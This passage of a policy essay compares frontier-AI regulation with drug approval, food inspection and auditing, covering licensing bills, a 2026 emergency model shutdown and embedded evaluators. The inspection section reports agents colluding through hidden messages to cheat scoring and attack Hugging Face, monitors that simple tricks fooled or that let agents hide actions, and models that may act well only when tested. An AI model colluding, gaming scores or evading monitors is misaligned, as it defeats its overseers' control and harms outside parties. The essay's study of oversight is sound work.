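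Requiring approval can also produce knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the AI Now project, has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A similar requirement might lead AI companies to learn more about their products, which even their own engineers understand poorly. But in Carpenter and Ezell's history, drug approval developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and the science of clinical trials, and depended on all three. An agency can make companies produce evidence only if somebody can say what good evidence would look like.

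The AI Now Institute does not recommend an approval agency. It thinks the FDA's approach carries over best to particular applications, where one can ask whether a product is safe and whether it works. For the underlying general-purpose model, it thinks listing all the possible harms in advance may be impossible, and it suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide. It reports that when participants in its project returned to the question of whether AI needs an FDA, many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form."

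### Where approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company run tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A law that makes developers test and publish but gives no one a veto does not meet this definition, and neither does a permit that a company gets by filling in a form. Carpenter and Ezell then ask what conditions an industry must meet for approval regulation to work, and find that frontier AI falls short in several ways.

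The agency must first know what it is approving. A drug molecule stays the same, so results from thousands of patients can be added together. But a model changes when the developer or a customer trains it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or connects it to tools that let it act on other computers, and either change can alter its risks. Requiring a new approval for every change would bring more applications than the agency could handle, while requiring none would mean that the model in use gradually came to differ from the one the agency had tested.

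The agency also needs to know what could go wrong. Drug reviewers look for liver damage because many drugs strain the liver, and they have decades of measurements and statistics to draw on. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell worry that testers will look only for disasters someone has already imagined. Before 2008, regulators made that mistake with stress tests of financial institutions, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

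Finally, the agency has to notice when a company disobeys. Carpenter and Ezell are less pessimistic about this. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could probably detect it, and the cost keeps the number of developers small. But cheaper methods could allow many more companies to develop these models, and some could work from countries with no such rules. Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

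The authors think the hardest problems are enforcement and the lack of well-defined, measurable risks, but they do not conclude that an approval system is impossible. American drug regulators gained the power to block drugs only after decades of scientific progress and a few disasters. AI regulation might grow in the same way, beginning with registration and reporting. The authors acknowledge that this approach has a flaw, because the worst AI accidents might leave conditions that are hard to escape, and a country that learned from one might not get to apply the lesson. A gradual approach therefore suits ordinary harms much better than the harms that make people want licences in the first place.

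### Approving too much and approving too little

A licensing agency with an imperfect test will approve some harmful models and hold back some useful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models would cause serious harm, and the agency's test catches nine in ten of the harmful models but wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones. The agency would stop 9 harmful models and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so more than nine-tenths of the models it blocked would be safe.

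That can still be a good bargain. Let *H* be the damage from releasing a harmful model and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Ignoring the cost of the tests themselves, the agency does more good than harm if

9 × *H* > 99 × *D*,

which means that *H* must be more than 11 times *D*. A model that gives bad tax advice might not meet that condition, while one that could help someone start a pandemic would meet it easily. But the quality of the test matters a great deal. If the agency merely tossed a coin, it would stop 5 harmful models and 495 safe ones, and *H* would have to exceed 99 times *D*.

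Officials have personal reasons to fear approving a dangerous drug more than delaying a good one. Victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can testify before Congress, but hardly anyone can say whose life an earlier approval would have saved. British patients could take beta blockers for high blood pressure years before American patients could, and critics of the FDA still cite such delays. The AI Now Institute quotes opponents of an FDA for algorithms, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing and related proposals a "recipe for technological stagnation". Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval is efficient even for medicines.

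When Tegmark and Ball disagreed over what a developer should have to prove, they were in effect arguing about these errors. Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the developer, so ignorance about a model would count against releasing it. This guards against approving a harmful model. Ball's objection that developers would have to prove a negative concerns the opposite error, holding back useful models. If no evidence could satisfy the agency, it would block all the useful models along with the harmful ones.

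Tegmark's answer is a numerical limit on risk, like the one for nuclear reactors. It would meet Ball's objection if AI companies could calculate that risk. Reactor engineers can estimate the odds of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they have observed for decades. AI developers have no similar data, so for now a strict limit would probably work as a ban on the most capable models. Tegmark might accept a ban on superintelligence, but a ban on a slightly better coding assistant would be much harder to defend.

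### Jayapal's charters

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, published the broadest American licensing proposal on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a legislative framework that she had not introduced as a bill by 28 November. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new National AI Charter Authority. All companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years.

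The charter is an operator's licence with many conditions. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. The framework also includes a product licence. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval.

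Jayapal takes national banks as her model, and Khan has endorsed the framework. But Congress does not vote on individual banks today, because the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, has issued national bank charters since 1863. The older practice was closer to Jayapal's idea. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for 20 years, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal after a fight that was at least as much about political power as about sound banking. A vote in Congress on whether OpenAI may continue to exist could easily be just as political.

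Several of the conditions have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Chartered companies could not take part in search or social media, or own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. The first restriction would apparently force Google to choose between its search engine and its AI models. These rules address Whittaker's complaint at Davos about concentrated data and computing power better than Tegmark's complaint about rats. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

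### Can the government license speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks, a requirement lawyers call prior restraint. A developer could claim this protection both for the model, as computer code it wants to publish, and for the model's answers, as words people want to read.

The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence, as if he were exporting a weapon. A trial judge sided with Bernstein, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question.

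The reply is that the government may regulate what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at the program's function. A similar defence would cover a licence that depended on whether a model could help someone break into a power grid, but it would not, and probably should not, cover one that depended on whether the model's answers were politically balanced. Also, other programmers could read Bernstein's source code, whereas nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model file. In the *Garcia* case, the Florida judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

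If courts did treat models as speech, they might allow licensing only with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship system because the censor did not have to decide quickly, go to court or carry the burden of proof. Putting the burden of proof on the licensing agency would reverse Tegmark's programme, because the agency would have to show that the model was dangerous. AI Now leaves the constitutional question open, though it suggests attaching a licence to the sale of a product rather than to its marketing, which is more obviously speech. On that reasoning, a licence to sell access to a model seems more likely to survive a legal challenge than a licence to publish the model itself.

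### Who can stop a model, and how fast

Suspension raises fewer theoretical problems than approval because officials can point to something that has gone wrong. In 1908 a Chicago cold-storage company complained to the Supreme Court that city inspectors wanted to seize and destroy, without a hearing, 47 barrels of poultry they said had gone bad. The Court allowed it because the company could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. Health departments still follow this principle when they close a restaurant kitchen before hearing from the owner.

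The equivalent powers over AI models differ a good deal:

| | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant closure | The local health authority | A hazard on the premises, such as rats or sewage | At once, with a hearing afterwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill in committee) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a listed kind of incident has occurred | At once, and an appeal does not pause the order |
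| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | When the judge rules |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission | Usually an investigation or evaluation of the model | No fixed deadline |
| Export-control letter (used in June 2026) | The Secretary of Commerce | An unpublished government assessment | The same evening |

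Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model and cut off its users. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

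The Secretary could act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A health inspector, by contrast, can act before anyone dies. But other parts of the definition are very loose. Even if nobody gets hurt, it covers a system that conceals an action from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the provision on unintended goals could cover many ordinary malfunctions, and the Secretary would have to decide which of them warranted a shutdown.

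The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack, which preceded the bill by days and began in an internal test of an unreleased model. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover a model that did exactly what a criminal asked.

A company that defies an order could be fined $20 million a day. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day. The fine would ruin the smallest of them. A company that earned $40 billion a year from its model, or about $110 million a day, could afford to pay while it fought the order in court. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

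Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, describes it as still an early, private draft. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend it.

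This standard is better than the Kill Switch Act in one way, because it would let a judge stop a model before anyone died. But it was written by a company that would have to follow it. It would not cover the suicides and delusions in the current lawsuits, however many there were, unless they resulted from one of the three listed dangers. Going to court could be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh the Commerce Department's tests against the developer's, and the developer would usually know far more about the model.

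In the European Union, the Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act this is a "request", but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, and it may first open a "structured dialogue" in which the company offers commitments. This process suits a persistent weakness in a model better than an emergency, such as someone using the model to attack a hospital.

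Jayapal's framework comes closest to restaurant regulation, because federal safety inspectors could trigger a company's emergency shutdown by direct order. However, closing a restaurant mostly sends its customers elsewhere, while switching off a widely used model might also stop the businesses that had built their services on it. The Kill Switch Act has the Secretary consider this when writing the rules, for instance by requiring companies to plan a move to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

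### The order of 12 June

A US government order led to the shutdown of two AI models before Congress had written a law for emergency shutdowns. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

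The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said that officials had told it orally about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that could make Fable 5 find flaws in software. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying such a standard to everyone would stop all new releases. These claims come from a company whose product had just gone off the market, and the government published nothing to check them against.

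Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control statute and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

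The department began to ease the controls after two weeks. On 26 June it let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. The shutdown had presumably hurt these users most, since a model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

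Anthropic also added a new filter. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*, it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests from programmers more often. This is a little like a restaurant owner blocking the rat holes before reopening. But Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency.

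Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, faced questions about this in Congress in July. Congresswoman Jayapal, who published her charter framework less than three months later, asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the same testing centre was responsible for assessing models, and that letters of this kind do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

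The Commerce Department showed that the government can take a model off the market within hours, as a health inspector can close a kitchen. Unlike the inspector, it kept its reasons secret. A restaurant owner can read the code, see the violation and work out what to fix, and his neighbours can compare the inspection report with those of other restaurants. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. The government cannot dispel that suspicion, even if it is wrong, while its reasons remain secret.

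The letter also gave officials something close to a licensing power. Trump's executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, but such a review is much less voluntary when the government can shut down the product. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed away. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman said the process was not quite optimal.

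Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". One such process would let officials issue an immediate order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it. This would be nearly as fast as the June letter, and the government would have to show a judge its evidence to keep the order in force.

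### Models that nobody can recall

All these powers depend on the developer still controlling the model. When people use Fable 5, their requests go to computers that Anthropic or its partners run, and the company can stop answering them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and run the model privately, without further contact with the developer. A user can also retrain that copy to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't restore them with a later update.

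In 2023, Meta shared a model called LLaMA with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the files online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete those already on people's own machines.

Food is easier to recall than an open AI model. A food company can trace a contaminated batch through codes and delivery records, the supply is limited, and whatever the company fails to recover will soon be eaten or go off. A model file never spoils, and anyone who has one can make perfect copies. The European Commission may order the recall of an open model, but the developer could do little more to comply than take down its own download page.

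The Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies that offer a model as a service. A developer that only published its weights would not be covered, but a large cloud company that ran the model for paying customers might be. An order against the cloud company could be useful, because most people would rather rent a large model than buy the expensive hardware to run it. It would do little to stop a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government that already had the weights.

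Officials therefore have to decide on open weights before publication, which again means licensing and raises its most awkward constitutional problem. A waiting period might be easier to defend than a full approval system. For example, a developer could offer a model only through its own servers for the first six months, then publish the weights if nothing serious had gone wrong. Officials could still have the model switched off during those months, but they would miss any hazard that took longer to appear.

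## Inspection: what inspectors would check and who would pay them

An official who can suspend a licence needs to know when to do so. Health departments find problems such as rats by sending inspectors into kitchens. Governments know much less about what happens inside frontier AI developers, and most of what they know comes from the companies. In 2026, outside evaluators worked inside two of these companies for the first time, which lets us compare an AI inspection with a restaurant inspection in some detail.

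### What makes a kitchen inspection informative

A restaurant inspector can insist on coming in because the owner accepts inspection as a condition of the permit and may lose the permit by refusing. She can also arrive unannounced, check the restaurant against a written code, and follow up.

Each of these is much less useful without the others. An owner who knows the date of the visit can clean the kitchen before the inspector uses her right of entry. Without a code, the inspector may leave with a bad impression but no violation to cite. And if nobody follows up, the owner can ignore her report.

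An AI inspector has almost none of this by right. No published American law lets an official enter a frontier developer's offices and examine its systems, and the EU AI Act gives the European Commission no comparable right. The evaluators who got inside in 2026 were there by invitation. They agreed the dates with the company, had no official code to measure it against, and could recommend fixes but not order them.

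Congress could give inspectors a right to enter AI companies, though probably with more formality than restaurant inspections involve. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. The Court makes exceptions for a few trades with a long history of close regulation, such as selling guns or liquor, but AI development is not yet an obvious candidate for one. Inspectors can get this kind of warrant without suspecting anyone of an offence, as long as they chose the company under a neutral plan. A judge can also issue it without warning the company, so the warrant requirement would slow surprise inspections but not prevent them.

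### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines inspections in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices. Until this year, most evaluators tested models over the internet before release. Such tests can show what a model can do, but little about how the company uses it internally or what would happen if it misbehaved there.

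The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent one staff member for three weeks. The evaluator tried to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and found that it missed some kinds of activity altogether and that simple tricks reliably fooled it. Anthropic fixed one of the faults within 24 hours. METR thought another would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's systems, which is probably the best argument for letting evaluators in. But the assessment covered only part of one company's defences, and METR did not report any test of what Anthropic's staff do after an alarm goes off.

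The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work separately, but many had tasks that could not be completed in the permitted way. Some of these agents found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat the automatic scoring. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests.

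Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits, because they pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back to see more. They had records from about 285 agents at first and about 1,300 by the end. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. An outside body evidently has some influence, even without legal powers, if it can write in a draft report that it was not shown something.

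OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents to its own infrastructure, and its plans for repairs. One researcher told the evaluators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they joined forces so readily, but training was outside the scope of the investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry would need to search the training data for similar episodes, and ideally see how the model behaved after training without them. Food investigators do something similar when they trace an outbreak past the restaurant to the farm that supplied the lettuce.

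The evaluators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and the records they received lacked roughly a tenth of the relevant activity. Those records were still far too long to read, so the evaluators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind most of the other attackers. This is like a health inspector relying on a suspect cook to summarise the security footage. METR warns that these agents made mistakes, tended to accept the attackers' view of events, and might have lied without anyone noticing.

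OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

A third exercise became public only in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how it monitors its own agents. They could see internal code and documents, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices the company issued them never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired everything that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the repairs, whereas a food inspector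 would normally revisit a restaurant after a serious violation.

These precautions reflect a reasonable fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to a competitor or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor without waiting.

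Both companies have since let in larger teams. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access for six people and compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people reading an AI company's output would spend most of their time trying to keep up. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator thezvi approves of all four choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but thinks OpenAI is giving them less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

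### How long, how sudden and how public

The companies and their evaluators have had to invent their terms as they went along. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, set out the main options and recommend some.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous. Fixed visits are easier to plan, but nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take, as the six days at OpenAI showed. The results also go out of date quickly. In the summer exercise, the evaluators examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. For comparison, each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. People who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise each other, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues elsewhere review their findings. The drawback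 of rotation is that it removes evaluators who have learned how the system works.

They are less enthusiastic about surprise. An evaluator needs vetting, a secure laptop and often an escort, and it is difficult to arrange these without the company noticing. Surprise also matters less when the evidence is hard to tidy up, as with months of computer records. A permanent team would make most of this problem disappear, because people who already have desks and passwords can simply ask to see something else on a Tuesday afternoon. (A model that can tell when it is being tested raises a separate difficulty, since it may behave well whenever anyone checks.)

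A company can influence what its employees tell an evaluator more easily than it can rewrite its records. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator with access to every employee may learn little if they all expect to be punished for talking.

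On publication, Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely embarrassed it, and the evaluators could tell readers when a removal affected their conclusions. The evaluators in 2026 accepted weaker terms:

- **The Hugging Face investigation.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR was able to state that, except where marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.
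- **The summer exercise at OpenAI.** The company received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.
- **Apollo's assessment, signed in November.** OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

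Earlier in the year, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a company block the whole report. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would make favourable reports less informative. If ten companies hosted evaluators and the four with bad results blocked publication, the public would see six favourable reports and no bad ones. Announcing every assessment when it began would help, because readers could then count the missing reports.

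The last choice is what to do when a company ignores a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues would first take it to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board. They would add a government body as a last resort, but only later, because companies may refuse to host volunteers who can report them to a regulator. METR's public account of the first Anthropic assessment describes no formal procedure for such cases. The comparison with a restaurant inspector is weakest here, because an inspector who finds sewage on the floor does not have to persuade the restaurant's board to act.

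### Writing audits into law

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than these voluntary arrangements. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that part of the law. A company could no longer cancel its audit because it expected bad news. But it would still choose the auditor, and a vaguely written framework might be easy to comply with. Annual audits are also infrequent for a company whose monitoring changes within weeks.

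California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Strict certifiers could then have lost customers, which would have put pressure on them to relax their standards. The bill would also have weakened liability on the basis of tests not yet known to be reliable. AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would not ensure that auditors were competent, but it would make it harder for a discredited auditor to start again under another name.

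The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would add audits of frontier developers to federal law. If Congress also preempted state rules, Illinois's annual audit might disappear, so the details of the federal audit would matter a great deal.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that inspects American stockbrokers and writes their rules. Its members fund it through fees. This model is attractive for AI because a private body could offer higher salaries than a government agency, hire engineers quickly and rewrite a test without waiting for Congress.

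But FINRA works under a public agency. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it, so a broker who dislikes the rules can't resign and keep trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. An AI body without compulsory membership and public oversight would be closer to the White House accord, whose signatories are free to leave. Even with both in place, FINRA and the Commission each examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and failed to discover his fraud. Hassabis's idea therefore seems better as a way to staff and pay for inspection under a public regulator than as a replacement for one.

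### Who pays the inspector

In 2008 a private auditor rated a Peanut Corporation of America factory in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Within a year, salmonella in the company's peanut products had made more than 700 people ill, and nine had died. The *New York Times* later reported that the company had paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to check the whole plant. He was an expert in fresh produce, did not know that peanuts easily carry salmonella, and was not required to test for it.

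The audit would probably have failed even if a disinterested party had paid for it. State inspectors also visited the plant in 2008 and reported only minor problems. Neither they nor the auditor saw the company's own laboratory results, which had shown salmonella. Nestlé, however, sent its own staff to two of the company's plants, in 2002 and 2006, when it was considering buying from the company, and turned it down both times. Nestlé had chosen people who knew what to look for, and it stood to lose if they were wrong.

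The best evidence on how to pay inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State law required the more polluting ones to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan let about half continue to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

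Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories also cut their pollution by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the improvement coming from the worst polluters. Because the changes were introduced together, it is impossible to tell how much was due to the pool and how much to the repeat measurements. Auditors may also have behaved better because they knew they were being studied, although repeat measurements are meant to have much the same effect by making auditors aware that their work may be checked.

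In a second experiment, published in 2018, the same four economists doubled the number of official inspections at some Gujarat factories, and compliance improved only slightly. The regulator had already been sending its inspectors to the factories it most suspected, so the extra visits went mainly to factories with less to find. A law that only required more AI audits might have a similarly small effect.

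It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. A second technician could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the readings, but there is no equivalent measurement of whether an AI company would notice an agent misbehaving. An auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient, and vague findings are, if anything, easier to soften than numbers.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though it does accept access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. It has publicly criticised at least one of them, Anthropic, which had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on invitations, which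 a health inspector does not. In its Hugging Face report, METR admits worrying that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate incidents, and says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and removals, though it stands by its conclusions.

Anthropic chose a more conventional arrangement for its first permanent evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but it will have to report anything serious it finds to a business partner that is also paying for the evaluation.

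| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant inspection | The health department | The public, often partly through permit fees | The health department |
| Peanut Corporation audit | The company | The company | Its customers |
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | The state regulator |
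| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI, with METR's agreement | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Who chooses the inspector seems to matter more than who pays. American banks and nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the cost of inspecting them, but they do not hire the inspectors. Even then, problems can arise when a company can choose which agency supervises it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis.

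The obvious design for frontier developers is a compulsory levy paid into a pool, which a public agency would use to pay the evaluators it assigns. The money would be easy to find. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, less than a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in each day. Qualified evaluators are much harder to find. A lottery among four or five organisations, some of which may have recently worked for the company in question, would be very different from the one in Gujarat. The agency could still choose from a short approved list and change the team every year or two, which would be better than letting the company choose.

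### Whether two inspectors would agree

Even an honest inspector with a detailed code can make mistakes. In an experiment published in 2017, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho worked with the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county to randomly assign half of its food inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs. The two inspectors saw the same kitchen at the same time and recorded violations separately before comparing notes. They disagreed 60% of the time.

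This went on for about four months, and the department used the disagreements to write clearer guidance and plan training. Across more than 28,000 ordinary inspections, which inspectors carried out alone, those in the experiment later cited 17% to 19% more violations than their colleagues. They also became more consistent with one another, so disagreement on this scale can be reduced. But these inspectors were trained, worked from a long and specific code, and could measure things like the temperature of chicken. AI evaluators have no common code and would probably disagree more.

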